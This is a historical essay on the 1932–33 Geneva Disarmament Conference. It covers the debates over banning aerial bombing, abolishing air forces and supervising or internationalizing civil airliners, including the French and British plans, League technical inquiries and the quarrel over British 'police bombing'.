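The Bureau discovered the gap when it resumed work. On 26 September it asked Salvador de Madariaga, the Spanish delegate, how to proceed, and he reported on 24 October.

De Madariaga began with the absolute ban on attacking civilians, which looked settled. He argued that it would remain "purely theoretical" unless states either confined bombing to military targets or abolished it altogether. He therefore advised the Bureau to deal with the abolition of bombing first and the ban on attacking civilians afterwards. This was sensible, but it meant that even the unconditional half of the July resolution now had to wait for an agreement on airliners.

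He also reported that little of that agreement existed. A sub-committee of the Air Commission had planned its study of civil aviation in three parts. After several months' work it had drafted only the first, a set of undertakings on aircraft, personnel, subsidies and publicity that went further than the 1930 draft convention. It had not yet drafted the second part, on supervision, or the third, on the international regime, and so had not reached the question on which the ban on bombing depended.

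Madariaga's own delegation had asked for full internationalization, but instead of proposing a regime himself, he recommended a new Air Committee that would "make proposals" on civil aviation and set limits for military aircraft. Any country on the Bureau could join. The Bureau could send the committee's report back for more work or pass it to a drafting committee. Final decisions would need the cooperation of all the countries principally concerned with aviation. These steps were normal League procedure, but they gave a government that disliked the idea several chances to delay it without voting against it.

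### Baldwin's speech and the British White Paper

On 9 November 1932 the Conservative MP Leo Amery asked the prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, whether the government had decided about abolishing military aviation and internationalizing civil aviation. MacDonald replied that the government would present its proposals at Geneva and to the House at the same time (Hansard). The next evening Stanley Baldwin, who led the largest party in MacDonald's coalition, gave the speech in which he said the bomber would always get through. Most of the speech, which the history blog Airminded (2007) reprints in full, is about disarmament.

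Baldwin went through the partial measures under discussion at Geneva and rejected each of them:

- If states reduced the size of aircraft, scientists would develop smaller and more powerful bombs.
- A ban on attacking civilians would fail as long as any bombing was legal, because munitions factories were essential targets and stood where people lived.
- A ban on bombing or bombers would not survive a war, because a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised.

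In July his own government had proposed limiting the size of aircraft, banning attacks on civilians and, with some qualifications, banning bombing. He now said that the time wasted on such questions at Geneva had reduced him to despair.

He concluded that the nations should abolish their air forces if possible. But that would leave civil aviation, "and in civil aviation you have your potential bombers". The whole question therefore depended on whether anyone could control airliners. He said of "international control" that "nobody knows quite what it means, and the subject has never been investigated". He wanted the countries with air forces, plus Germany, to hold an inquiry, which he expected to take a long time.

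The remark was unfair to the French, who had supplied a long memorandum in April, and to the Air Commission's sub-committee. But the conference had indeed adopted the words "international regime" in its July resolution without deciding what they meant.

Baldwin's reasoning also raises a problem for his conclusion. If a desperate government will break any promise not to bomb, it will also break a promise not to arm its airliners, and inspectors will be of little use once war begins. His argument therefore favors internationalization over supervision, because an international owner can at least influence how many large aircraft are available to a government. Airminded interprets the speech as support for internationalizing civil aviation, which seems too strong, since Baldwin spoke only of control and asked for a study of whether it was feasible.

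A week later, on 17 November, the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, presented the government's formal proposals at Geneva. The government published them as a White Paper, Cmd. 4189. According to Baldwin's later summary in Hansard (1933), the government had proposed "a thorough examination of the practicability" of effective international control of civil aviation. He added, quoting the air minister, that such control must not hamper the development of flying.

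Simon also proposed an immediate limit on the unladen weight of military aircraft, the kind of measure Baldwin had just called futile, but he named no figure. A month later an MP asked whether the government would support 1,600 kg, which a group of eight powers had suggested, or the 650 kg that Italy preferred. Anthony Eden, a junior Foreign Office minister, answered that Britain wanted the lowest figure that could win general agreement (Hansard, 1932). Requiring general agreement would let the most reluctant air power choose the limit.

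The proposals also put Germany at a disadvantage. According to the newspaper report *A Turning Point*, Simon considered it "not unreasonable" to expect Germany to withhold any claim to military aircraft while the examination went on. During a long inquiry, the other powers would keep their air forces, while Germany, which had walked out of the conference in July over equality of rights, would still have none.

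### France's second plan

France had put forward its second plan on 14 November, three days before Simon spoke. The League of Nations' *Memorandum by the French Delegation* (1932) builds on the July resolution and proposes that states prohibit all bombing and abolish their bombers, on the conditions set out in that resolution. A general treaty would settle the principles, and a special arrangement for Europe would add the details. France presented the plan as an indivisible whole, as it had in February.

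For airlines, the plan proposed a European Air Transport Union, which would entrust "the management and supervision" of public air transport in Europe to an international body and apply safeguards against the military use of civil aircraft. This was a narrower form of internationalization than France had proposed in April, when it wanted Unions throughout the world that owned every large civil aircraft. The November text covers only public transport in Europe, does not mention ownership or a weight limit, and drops the League's right to requisition airliners. Airlines in America and Asia would have faced only whatever rules the general treaty contained.

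A union limited to Europe had the advantages of covering the air routes that most worried France and not requiring the consent of the United States or Japan. It still required Britain's consent, because France wanted "all the great air Powers of Europe", including those off the continent, to join the air arrangement, though it excused Britain from the continental system it proposed for armies.

The plan went further than the first one on military forces. France argued that if states gave up bombing, the League would need a way to punish violations immediately. National air forces would therefore keep specialized units at the League's disposal, with more powerful aircraft than ordinary units had. France also proposed a permanent "organically international air force" maintained by the League. States would hand over the bombers they were abolishing, and the League would recruit volunteers of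 different nationalities under a quota system. Direct recruitment settled who would fly the League's bombers, which France had not explained in February, and avoided the danger that a national squadron would go home in a crisis. The memorandum still does not explain where the force would be based, or how the League would replace its aircraft once national bombers no longer existed.

France also revised its rules for deciding when to act. In its proposed security system for continental Europe, the League's Council would decide by majority, which removed the single-government veto that could have paralyzed the first plan. The Council would order help for a victim as soon as it had established that an attack or invasion had taken place. A standing commission of foreign diplomats and military attachés in each country would establish the facts. But France wrote these rules for the European system,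 and it did not state whether a majority could also send the League's bombers into action.

### The British proposals of early 1933

When the conference resumed at the end of January 1933, Britain suggested that delegates agree on a program of work as soon as they finished their general discussion of the French plan. The League of Nations' *Draft Proposals by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933), dated 30 January, went to delegations for discussion in February.

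Britain wanted the Bureau to set up a committee of "the principal air Powers" at once. The committee would examine whether states could abolish military aircraft and bombing entirely, in combination with "effective international control of civil aviation". Baldwin had asked for this inquiry, with nearly the same restriction on who could take part, although the text does not specify whether Germany would have a seat. The committee was the third body in less than a year to be given the question of civil aviation, after the Air Commission's sub-committee and Madariaga's Air Committee.

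The Bureau would first fix the maximum weight of military aircraft, decide whether to scrap the heavier ones, and set the number each state could keep. This order suited a government that wanted some result even if the committee failed. But once states had agreed on the size of their air forces, they would have had less reason to make concessions on airlines in order to abolish military aviation.

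Supporters of the French Unions and supporters of inspection could both vote for "effective international control" because the word "control" was ambiguous. In English it can mean command, while the French *contrôle* usually means checking.

### The MacDonald draft convention

Britain settled the ambiguity with the draft treaty that MacDonald presented on 16 March. Article 34 abolishes bombing "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions", an exception that does not appear in the January text. Article 35 instructs a Permanent Disarmament Commission, on which every party would have a seat, to work out the best possible schemes for abolishing military and naval aircraft completely. Abolition "must be dependent on the effective supervision of civil aviation". If supervision proved impossible, the commission would instead determine the minimum number of aircraft that each country needed.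 In either case it would report to a second disarmament conference.

In July 1932 the ban on bombing had depended on an international regime for large civil aircraft. The MacDonald draft instead applied that condition to the abolition of air forces, while states would ban bombing straight away, backed only by national ownership and inspection. Even for abolition, Britain now asked only for supervision. Abolition most needed a strong measure, because it would have left airliners as the only large aircraft in the world.

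The schemes were also a long way off. Governments first had to sign and ratify the treaty, and the commission would meet within three months after it took effect. The commission would then study a question that two committees had already failed to settle, and a second conference would have to agree. Until then, the treaty's limits would apply.

Under those limits, as given in the League of Nations text, Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States could each have 500 military airplanes in commission. The other limits ranged from 200 for Poland, Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia and Spain (which had wanted to abolish air forces) down to 25 for Finland and Portugal. The 26 limits total 5,075 airplanes, and each country could keep a further 25 percent in reserve. Germany was not listed, and unlisted countries that had no military aircraft on 1 January 1933 could not acquire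 any. The draft would therefore have replaced the Versailles clauses that barred Germany from having military aircraft, but kept the ban itself.

The draft banned military airplanes weighing more than 3 tons unladen, except troop-carriers and flying boats, which states only had to report each year. Governments would destroy half of the banned airplanes by 30 June 1936 and the rest by the end of the treaty's term. The limit was generous, almost double the 1,600 kg that the eight powers had suggested. It would have allowed a warplane as heavy as Britain's airliner type O, which could lift more than one and a half tons. The draft banned most bombing but left states with aircraft that could do it, and the exception for police bombing gave colonial powers a reason to keep crews in practice.

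Annex II contains the rules for civil aviation. Its preamble explains that they had to apply worldwide and, to be generally acceptable, had to involve "the minimum interference" with existing organizations. Supervision would work like this:

1. A government forbids the construction of civil aircraft for eventual use in war, and any design feature that would make it easier to install military fittings. It licenses no aircraft that breaks these rules.
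2. Each year it sends the League the number of its civil aircraft and the unladen and maximum weight of each one.
3. For every aircraft above x tons, it also reports the license at once, certifies that the machine obeys the rules, and gives its purpose, normal route and usual station.
4. League representatives may inspect any civil aircraft at all reasonable times.
5. If an inspector believes that an aircraft breaks the rules, the League informs the government, which must immediately suspend or cancel the license while an investigation takes place.

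Britain compared the result to the registers of shipping kept by Lloyd's. Under the French plan, an airliner that reached the threshold x would have passed to an international owner, while the British draft only required governments to submit more paperwork at that point.

Still, this was an advance on the 1930 draft convention, because the rules covered private builders and the League could inspect. The League would have had easier access to airliners than to bombers in one respect, since an inspector could visit a civil aircraft without a vote. The Permanent Disarmament Commission could investigate a country's armaments against its wishes only with the votes of two-thirds of all its members, not just those present.

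Inspectors could ground an airliner with hidden bomb racks, but not an ordinary large airliner with a long range and a heavy load, which according to Groves already had most of what a bomber needed. Annex II also did not limit the number of such aircraft. Governments could not subsidize air lines for military purposes, but they could do so for "economic, administrative and social" ones, and almost any route would qualify. A country could therefore have built a very large fleet of airliners, reported all of them, and passed every inspection.

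Abolishing air forces remained an official aspiration after the conference. In February 1935, when Britain was discussing an air pact with other powers, the MP Geoffrey Mander asked whether a limit of 500 aircraft each would be only an interim arrangement until states abolished military aviation under Article 35. Simon replied that the talks were not far enough along for him to make any statement (Hansard, 1935).

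## Could airliners serve as bombers? The technical inquiries

Every plan to control airliners assumed that governments could turn them into useful bombers. In the spring of 1932 the Air Commission ran two inquiries relevant to this assumption. In one, it asked governments for facts about their civil aviation. In the other, its members tried to decide which military aircraft were the most offensive.

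### What governments reported

The first questionnaire, dated 18 March 1932, asked who supervised civil aviation in each country, which companies ran the air lines, how the state subsidized them, and how far they had flown in 1931. The second, dated 22 March, asked for the horsepower, number of passengers, fuel capacity, freight space and permitted useful load of every commercial aircraft that could carry at least four people. Useful load is everything an aircraft lifts beyond its own weight, including crew and fuel. The questions did not cover speed, range or unladen weight. But the French plan depended on unladen weight, and Britain supplied that figure without being asked.

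Thirty-three governments answered the first questionnaire and 25 the second, counting the late replies in the League of Nations' *Addendum to the Collection of Replies to the Questionnaires* (1932). Of the great powers, only Britain and Japan described their airliners in reply to the second. France, Italy and the Soviet Union did not answer it, and Germany and the United States answered without describing their fleets. The German government would give the details only after states had concluded a convention on publishing such information, and the American government kept no records in the form requested.

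The table combines both sets of replies, which the League of Nations published in May. The French distance covers only the European network in 1932 and comes from Bouché, who later surveyed the European airlines for the League.

| Country | Distance flown by airlines, 1931 | Airline passengers, 1931 | Aircraft for four or more people | Public support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 77.0 million km | 522,345 | At least 1,085, including private ones | Mail contracts |
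| Germany | 10.4 million km | 99,000 | Not given | Rate per km, varying with the type of airplane |
| France | 6.8 million km (see above) | Not compared | Not given | Based on load, speed and difficulty of route |
| Italy | 4.4 million km | 33,650 | Not given | Mainly fixed annual grants |
| Japan | 3.2 million km | 7,675 | 30 commercial | 898,068 yen, based on distance |
| Britain | 1.4 million km | Not given | 48 commercial | £551,000 planned for 1932–33 |

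American airlines flew more than twice as far in 1931 as all of Europe's subsidized airlines did in 1932, but they were an ocean away from any city that Europeans feared might be bombed.

Few governments reported how many pilots they had. The United States had 17,701 licensed pilots, of whom 9,226 could fly only privately. Britain had 315 pilots licensed for public transport and 2,091 private pilots. A private pilot who flew a two-seater in good weather at weekends would have needed much more training to fly a loaded bomber across a frontier at night, so 315 is probably the better guide to Britain's wartime reserve.

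Hungary's reply shows the weakness of relying on governments to describe their own aviation. Its peace treaty, like Germany's, banned it from having an air force. Hungary reported five airliners, but also 22 state aircraft, averaging 420 horsepower, for photography, weather observation and "scientific services". It listed 5.2 million pengő of public money for these state aircraft and 200,000 for the national airline. The government did not explain what the scientific aircraft did, and a questionnaire could not establish whether they had a military purpose.

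Counting aircraft by country of registration could also mislead. The Sindicato Condor was legally a Brazilian airline, and its 12 Junkers and Dornier seaplanes appeared in Brazil's list. According to the Brazilian delegation's reply in the League of Nations addendum, the group behind Luft-Hansa, the main German airline, helped finance the Sindicato Condor.

### What a bomber had to carry

For its other inquiry, the Air Commission studied what an aircraft needed in order to attack different targets. The French delegation had supplied the questions and a set of draft answers. The main figures in the League of Nations text are these:

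| Target | Bombs | Useful load |
|---|---|---|
| Troops and convoys in the open | 40 to 50 of 10 kg, or 20 to 30 of 50 kg | 1,200 to 3,000 kg |
| Air bases | 20 to 40 of 50 to 100 kg | At least 3 tons |
| Warships | A torpedo, or 600 to 1,250 kg of bombs | At least 4,500 to 5,000 kg |
| Permanent fortifications | Not specified | 5,000 to 6,000 kg for serious results |
| Cities | Gas or incendiary bombs | Anything beyond the pilot |

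Of the 48 larger commercial aircraft on the British list, 35 could lift the 1,200 kg needed against troops in the open, and 16 could lift the three tons needed against an air base. Only three could lift enough to damage a fortress seriously, but all 48 could have carried something to drop on a city.

The last row of the table was a problem for anyone who hoped to protect civilians with a weight limit. If a small load of gas or incendiaries was enough, then a light aircraft that any citizen could own was also a threat, provided it had the range. But the row was a judgment about weapons and panic. Delegates voted 23 to 12 to include the study in their report, and eleven delegations reserved their position on the figures.

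Range complicated the comparison, because the more fuel an aircraft carried, the fewer bombs it could lift. Pan American's company in Argentina reported that its Commodore flying boat ordinarily carried 900 kg of fuel and oil, which left 1,178 kg for passengers, mail and cargo. The company normally put only 300 American gallons of fuel in tanks that held 640. Filling them would have roughly doubled the range but added about 900 kg, leaving around 250 kg for bombs. However, the American authorities allowed the Commodore to take off some 720 kg heavier than the company did. An operator who used the full allowance could have carried nearly a ton of bombs with full tanks, and a government at war might have exceeded even that limit.

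An airliner also lacked bomb racks, a release mechanism, a bombsight and guns. The German delegation defined an aircraft as military if it had fittings for carrying or aiming weapons, had military markings, had been ordered from the factory for the armed forces, had a military crew under orders, or had been owned or requisitioned by an armed force. An inspector could have checked for fittings and markings in peacetime. But an ordinary airliner would have become military under the last test only when the government requisitioned it, which would have been too late for inspection to help.

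Guns and speed mattered mainly because a bomber might meet fighters. The experts could estimate how much an aircraft could lift, but its value as a bomber also depended on how many fighters the treaty let the defenders keep.

### Why the experts weighed aircraft empty

Useful load is the most relevant quantity for bombing, but it is difficult to limit directly because it is partly an administrative decision. Belgium listed 17 airliners with the same horsepower and number of passengers, but their permitted useful loads ranged from 1,385 to 1,837 kg. A government could raise an airliner's permitted load by issuing a new certificate.

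An inspector can check an aircraft's empty weight with a scale. Even the delegations that also wanted to limit horsepower and wing area conceded that states could measure these less accurately than weight. Horsepower was especially contentious. A committee of experts had produced rules for measuring it in 1931, but Italy then proposed a slightly different definition, and the delegations that wanted to limit only weight doubted that any definition would be satisfactory. They also feared that limits on engines and wings would hold back aircraft design.

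France preferred to limit weight alone, but its April concession on engine power made sense. If a treaty restricts only empty weight, a manufacturer can lighten the structure, fit a stronger engine, and produce an airplane that meets the limit and lifts more. The delegations that wanted three measures thought three imperfect ones would be more reliable than one.

Types A and B on the British list, like types J and O, differed in ways that a limit on horsepower would not have captured. Types A and B both had 2,220 horsepower, and type B was about 180 kg lighter when empty. But type B could lift 1,300 kg more, and it held 740 gallons of fuel to type A's 500. It would have been a much better bomber, although it seated 18 people and type A seated 41. Wing area may account for some of the difference, but Britain did not report it. The commission generally felt that technical progress would force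 states to keep revising any formula.

### Offensive aircraft

The commission tried to determine which aircraft were offensive, but its conclusion was too general to threaten any air force. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932), the commission resolved on 18 May that all air armaments could be used offensively to some extent, without prejudice to their defensive uses. Italy tried to delete the reference to defensive uses and lost by 18 votes to 12.

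Germany wanted the commission to class all military aviation as offensive. Its delegates argued that a country without fighters or anti-aircraft guns could not distinguish between more and less aggressive aircraft, because it was helpless against all of them. The commission rejected the proposal by 22 votes to 7. Four of the seven votes came from Germany, Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria, whose peace treaties denied them air forces. China, Turkey and the Soviet Union cast the others.

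Other votes followed national interests in the same way. Sixteen delegations accepted a finding that aircraft based on ships had greater scope for attack. The United States and Portugal voted against it, and Britain shared the American objection. Both Britain and the United States had aircraft carriers.

In one case the delegations divided over whether to mention a point that none of them denied. Nineteen, including Britain, France, Japan and the United States, wanted the report to state that the aircraft most effective against another country's defenses might also be the most effective for defending one's own. The other 22 thought this unnecessary to mention. More technical knowledge would not have resolved the dispute. If the best bombers were also good defensive weapons, governments had a reason to keep them, and each delegation already knew whether it wanted to make that argument.

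A suggestion simply to name bombers as the most offensive type of aircraft failed because bombers overlapped with scouts. According to the study, large aircraft were also hard to condemn because long-range scouts needed useful loads of 3,000 to 6,500 kg, and troop transports for overseas territories needed three to six tons, as much as most bombers.

The commission did not yet want to discuss the internationalization or control of civil aviation, but it adopted a conclusion on civil aircraft, with Germany and Austria abstaining. Hungary declared that a country without military aircraft could not incorporate civil ones into its armed forces. The Soviet delegation considered it unnecessary to mention civil aircraft because they were not weapons. Hungary's argument served its own interests, since a country with no air force had more reason than any other to want to use its airliners as bombers.

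### Rules on aircraft, staff, money and publicity

The commission left civil aviation to its sub-committee. According to de Madariaga, the sub-committee's draft undertakings covered material, personnel, subsidies and publicity. The governments' replies to the questionnaires give some idea of the obstacles that rules in each area would have faced.

Rules on material could do little about parts that were equally useful in airliners and bombers. An uninstalled engine, for example, has no military features for an inspector to find. Time magazine reported that Britain had sold 80 Armstrong Siddeley engines to Germany, and that the French embassy had warned that such powerful engines might easily go into bombers. The British government curtly dismissed the warning.

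Many governments had never separated civil from military aviation staff. Yugoslavia's directorate of civil aviation was part of its air force command. In Greece, military airmen ran the wireless service for both kinds of flying. The Belgian government told the League of Nations that its civil and military aviation organizations were entirely separate, but its transport department paid civil flying schools for helping to train military pilots. France had just moved its civil aviation services from the air ministry to the ministry of public works. This made the formal separation clearer, but the pilots and aircraft stayed the same.

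The American reply is the best evidence on subsidies. The United States paid its airlines for carrying mail, and added bonuses for night flying, radio equipment, passenger capacity and aircraft with several engines. Its delegation insisted that the government did not encourage militarily valuable features in civil airplanes, or even inquire about them. Both statements could be true, because large, well-equipped aircraft that could fly at night were better for carrying passengers and mail and also better for carrying bombs. A ban on subsidies with a military purpose would not have covered these payments.

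The replies to the second questionnaire show how little information governments would publish voluntarily. Germany's promise to give full details under a convention suggests that a binding rule would have produced more of it. Published lists could have alerted neighbors to a sudden growth in a country's fleet, though not to how the government intended to use it.

The Air Commission met for the last time on 17 March 1933, the day after Britain presented its draft treaty. In April 1936 the under-secretary for air, Sir Philip Sassoon, told Parliament that the air minister saw no chance at that time of progress on supervising civil aviation (Hansard (1936)).

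### Civil fleets as air power, and the cost of running them

Groves wanted to count every airliner as a second-class bomber. He had written his study at the League's request, but it did not represent the League's views. According to League of Nations minutes, the secretary of its air transport committee told members in July 1930 that the experts had written on their own responsibility and definitely disagreed on certain points.

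His proposal also required some way to compare fleets, and the result depends heavily on the method. According to traffic figures that Bouché collected for 1932, Luft-Hansa's European services flew 4.5 times as far as Britain's services in Europe and to Egypt. But German aircraft carried an average of three to four passengers and British aircraft carried twelve, so Germany's passenger traffic (passengers multiplied by distance) was only 1.3 times as large. Measured by the total carrying capacity flown, full or empty, Germany was ahead by about 2.4 to 1. These ratios all describe transport, and to turn one into a number of bombers, an air staff would have needed the list of aircraft that Germany had not supplied.

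Groves was more convincing on the general point that a busy airline maintains pilots, mechanics, workshops and airfields that a government can use in war. No weight limit would have removed these, and internationalization would have moved only some of them out of a government's reach.

Bouché was investigating whether Europe could run its air routes more cheaply. The League's committee had asked him to work out a minimum program of services for a main network, assuming new pooling agreements, no overlapping services and aircraft suited to the traffic. His answer would have been a good test of the French claim that internationalization would save money.

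Bouché had great difficulty getting the data. Only four members of the sub-committee gave their views on how to run the network, and one pointed out that existing statistics were of very little value because airlines often used unsuitable aircraft. When he asked the airlines' association for a list of pools and examples of their terms, it replied that it could not answer. Governments took until November 1933 to send all their figures, interpreted the questions in different ways, and treated some of the information as confidential. Bouché warned that his results could be "only approximately correct".

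The airlines do seem to have wasted capacity. Luft-Hansa filled 42.5 percent of the capacity it flew in Europe, the French airlines 51 percent and the British 70 percent. Across the whole area, the average airliner carried fewer than four passengers. A single owner could presumably have cut some of these services and filled the rest.

But airlines were already sharing some routes. Luft-Hansa listed pooling agreements with companies in Switzerland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Italy and elsewhere, and it ran the line from Berlin to Paris jointly with the French company Farman. Austria's airline operated only three of its 18 lines alone. Where two companies already shared a route and its proceeds, common ownership would have saved less than it would have where they competed. Some aircraft were also half empty because few people could afford to fly. The French claim was plausible, but traffic figures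 alone could not show how much of the loss came from duplication.

### Airliners at war

Within a few years, manufacturers in several countries were building airliners and bombers from common designs. The best-known case is the Junkers Ju 52. The three-engined version first flew in 1932 and became Luft-Hansa's standard airliner. In 1934, while Germany was secretly building an air force, Junkers received orders for a bomber version. It could carry up to 1,500 kg of bombs and had two defensive machine guns, one in a bin that the crew lowered beneath the fuselage.

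The Ju 52 supports Groves's claim that an airline and a bomber squadron wanted many of the same things. It weighed more than five tons empty, so under most of the weight limits that delegations had in mind, the French plan would have transferred the civil version to the international service. But Germany created its bomber force by ordering new bombers from the factory that made the airliners, not by converting Luft-Hansa's aircraft. Under the French plan, that factory would have stayed in Germany and kept building large aircraft for the international service.

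The Spanish Civil War tested both kinds of conversion. Spain had reported only nine larger commercial aircraft to the League of Nations in 1932. When the army rebelled in July 1936, the government used Fokker and Douglas airliners as makeshift bombers in the first weeks. This was close to the sudden conversion that the delegates at Geneva had feared, with few modern fighters to oppose it. The airliners could deliver bombs, but there were far too few to be decisive, so this is weak evidence about what a fleet of hundreds would have done to a large city.

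Germany sent Ju 52s to the rebels that summer. They were most important for carrying thousands of soldiers from Morocco to the Spanish mainland, which the rebels could not easily do by sea. They also served as bombers but became vulnerable once Soviet fighters reached the government side in the autumn. Ju 52s helped bomb Guernica in April 1937, when Germany was already replacing them with faster bombers. During the Second World War the Ju 52 was mainly a transport. The Geneva proposals treated airliners chiefly as potential bombers, and Britain's draft treaty exempted military troop-carriers from its weight limit.

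Other designs had mixed results. The Italian Savoia-Marchetti SM.79 began as a fast passenger aircraft and became one of Italy's main bombers. In the United States, Lockheed turned its Model 14 airliner into the Hudson, which the Royal Air Force used widely for patrols and attacks at sea. Germany armed the Focke-Wulf Condor, a long-range airliner, to attack Atlantic shipping. It sank many ships, but its airframe was too weak for military loads, and several broke apart on landing.

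These conversions worked best when engineers redesigned the aircraft and a factory built new ones, which took months or years. They are therefore stronger evidence for controlling factories and designs than for fearing a sudden attack with airliners. The countries involved also had fighters and purpose-built bombers, so the conversions don't show how dangerous airliners would have been if the conference had abolished both.

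## What governments said in public at Geneva

Governments took positions on the French plan within days of hearing it in February 1932, a month before the Air Commission first asked for descriptions of airliners. They talked mostly about the proposed League forces and very little about airlines. They returned to airlines a year later, when Britain proposed studying whether states could abolish air forces. Only four governments then formally declared international control of civil aviation unacceptable, and only for regions outside Europe.

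### First reactions, February 1932

German delegates protested that this was a disarmament conference and asked where the disarmament was in what Tardieu had said. According to Time's *Arms for Disarmament*, they called his plan "a beautiful fable lacking a moral". The Italians joked that Tardieu, facing 57 armed states, had proposed to create a 58th. Lord Cecil, who in 1922 had himself wanted League members to earmark aircraft for one another's defense, thought France should first say which arms it would give up. Simon offered to abolish poison gas and submarines. Looking directly at the French delegates, he added that nobody still believed in securing peace by preparing for war.

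The magazine quoted no American or Soviet delegate on the plan and offered its own opinions instead. It predicted that the United States, which had refused to join the League, would never place its forces at the League's disposal. It also said that France was proposing exactly what Soviet propagandists accused the capitalist powers of plotting, an international force to use against Russia.

France had some support. The Czechoslovak foreign minister, Edvard Beneš, said his country was ready to accept Tardieu's proposals, but Denmark opposed them, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Limiting Armaments* (1932). The New Zealand Herald's *Disarmament Conference* (1932) reported that Australia's delegate, Sir Granville Ryrie, considered the international police force impracticable.

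These reactions are poor evidence of what governments thought about internationalizing the airlines. Denmark opposed the French plan but agreed with much of its chapter on airliners, having said it would accept either internationalization or strict control of civil aviation. Ryrie complained about the police force, and none of the German, Italian or British remarks mentioned airliners. Because France had offered its proposals as a whole, a government could dismiss them over the League's army without saying who should own large airliners.

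Many delegates could not have committed their governments. Time reported that only 20 of the 57 held full powers to act for them.

### The air debate of February 1933

On 16 February 1933 the General Commission took up Britain's proposals on air forces and civil aviation. Eden argued that air development would "bring stark tragedy in its train" unless governments regulated it. He said governments could not abolish air armaments or remove the threat of bombing without international control of civil aviation. The American delegate, Hugh Gibson, replied that such control was neither feasible nor desirable for the United States because of its peculiar geographical position, according to the Evening Post's *British Proposals* (1933).

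Gibson had a point, since no airliner of the time could have carried a useful load of bombs across the Atlantic. The United States had by far the busiest airlines in the world, and it would have put them under foreign control to guard against a danger it hardly faced. But if every state had scrapped its air force, his position would have left the largest fleet of potential bombers outside any international check. Canada was the neighbor with most reason to worry about this, but it evidently wasn't worried, since its delegation drafted a joint statement against control five weeks later.

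The Taranaki Daily News' *Regulation of Aviation* (1933) reported that the commission had appointed an 18-member committee, under Madariaga, to draw up the questions of principle raised by the British proposal and its amendments. The conference was still deciding what to ask about the Unions ten months after France had supplied its memorandum on them.

On 22 March the Canadian delegation was circulating a draft answer to the Air Commission's questions to governments about civil aviation. The commission had held its last meeting five days earlier, so it never met to discuss the answer.

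### The declaration of 3 April

According to the US State Department's *List of Papers*, Canada wrote its draft on behalf of four non-European states: Japan, India, Canada and the United States. Washington approved the text on 28 March. The State Department's *Index* shows that India approved it too, but when Simon later told Parliament which governments had made the declaration, he named Argentina, Canada, Japan and the United States. India may have dropped out because Britain, which still directed its foreign policy, was asking for international control at the time and would have been embarrassed by an Indian signature.

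According to Simon's summary of the declaration in Hansard (1934), the four governments rejected both internationalization and international control outside Europe because they saw "insuperable difficulties" in applying them fairly there.

This objection was narrower than it sounds. The four did not object to Europeans internationalizing their own airlines, which was all France had asked for in its second plan. They could also cite the conference's July 1932 resolution, which exempted regions where an international regime was "not suitable". Simon's summary does not mention supervision, the weaker measure on which Britain had just based its draft treaty.

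Geography was a much better excuse for some of the four than for others. The United States had an ocean on either side, but Japan was within flying distance of China and the Soviet Union, and its forces had recently fought in Manchuria and at Shanghai. East Asia was therefore an obvious region where airliners might need supervision.

The declaration also made it harder to confine the problem to Europe. Under the British draft, states could abolish their air forces only if they could effectively supervise civil aviation. Japan and the United States were two of the six powers with the largest allowance of military aircraft. If they kept their airliners free of control, the Soviet Union would have had to consider giving up its air force while uncontrolled Japanese airliners operated nearby. Britain and France had to consider their Asian territories as well. A European union of airlines might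 still have been worth having, but it could not have assured these powers that abolishing military aviation was safe.

### The quarrel over police bombing

The General Commission discussed Britain's proposed ban on bombing on 27 May 1933 and passed the article at first reading, which left governments free to seek changes later. The New Zealand Herald's *Aerial Bombing* (1933) said that Britain's exception for "police purposes" in outlying regions caused a storm. Critics said sarcastically that Britain apparently meant to reserve bombing for people inside its own frontiers, and asked why remote regions should enjoy this benefit of civilization when people nearer the capital could not.

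Wellington Koo of China condemned bombing and described what his country had suffered in foreign raids. The American delegate, Hugh Wilson, wanted the ban to be "absolute, unqualified and universal". He argued that people were coming to regard bombing as a crime and that the conference should use this conviction. He said it would lose its moral force if the treaty allowed exceptions.

Eden replied that bombing unruly tribes made it unnecessary to send large numbers of troops, which would cause more casualties, and that a warning was usually enough. He did not think that Iraq, which had become independent the year before, would give up the option. The Taranaki Daily News' *To Abolish Bombing* (1933) reported that Britain was prepared to name the regions it had in mind. Eden also reminded delegates that the British figures would cut air forces by half.

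The United States and Britain each sought a regional exemption from a rule that would have disadvantaged it. The United States wanted a universal rule on bombing but an exemption from control of airlines, while Britain wanted worldwide rules for airliners but an exemption from the ban on bombing.

The British government came under pressure from both opponents and supporters of the exception. On 30 May George Lansbury, the Labour leader, asked whether it would reconsider. Baldwin answered that the government had announced the exception in its White Paper of November 1932, and that the House could not expect ministers to change a deliberate policy "because objection has been taken to it" (Hansard, *Disarmament Conference British Air Policy*, 1933). The next day Captain Harold Balfour, who supported the exception, asked for an assurance that no outside body would limit how many police aircraft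 Britain kept in any one area. The government replied that it would use its aircraft as and where it thought fit, subject to whatever international regulations states finally agreed (Hansard, 1933). A cap for each region, which would have been an obvious compromise, was therefore still possible.

Balfour's questions also showed how broadly "police purposes" might be interpreted. He wanted aircraft to protect Aden and the Sudan from "aggression from exterior forces", which is ordinary defense. In March he had asked for the same protection for Iraq. Baldwin replied that there was no immediate hurry about the conclusions the conference might reach (Hansard, 1933).

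The House of Commons debated the matter at length on 5 July (Hansard, *Foreign Office*). Lansbury called the police defense a scandal "on the lips of an Englishman". He read out an account of an attack in southern Africa in which government forces surrounded a whole tribe in the hills, with its women, children and cattle, while aircraft and mountain guns fired on them at will. This was the 1922 suppression of the Bondelswarts, a South African operation rather than a British one. Lansbury reminded members that they had cheered Baldwin's speech on the horrors of bombing, and asked whether they would now cheer the exception. His party wanted to abolish air warfare completely and internationalize aviation.

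Leo Amery made the fullest case for keeping the exception. He argued that tribesmen who had once fought with homemade guns now had modern rifles, so British ground troops had lost much of their old superiority, which aircraft restored cheaply. Over ten years on the Indian frontier, he said, bombing had caused insignificant losses to both airmen and tribes compared with the old ground expeditions. He also argued that Iraq could not have survived without the air force, and that an Indian federation would fail if it had to pay for a much larger army. In June, Captain Balfour had already called aircraft the "sole economical means" of meeting treaty obligations in certain territories, according to Hansard (1933).

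Amery gave no casualty figures to support his claim that bombing saved lives. The British government had asked the Government of India and the ambassador in Iraq for their views, which might have helped to test his claims. In April, MacDonald told an MP that ministers had fully considered these views but that publishing the despatches would not be in the public interest (Hansard, 1933).

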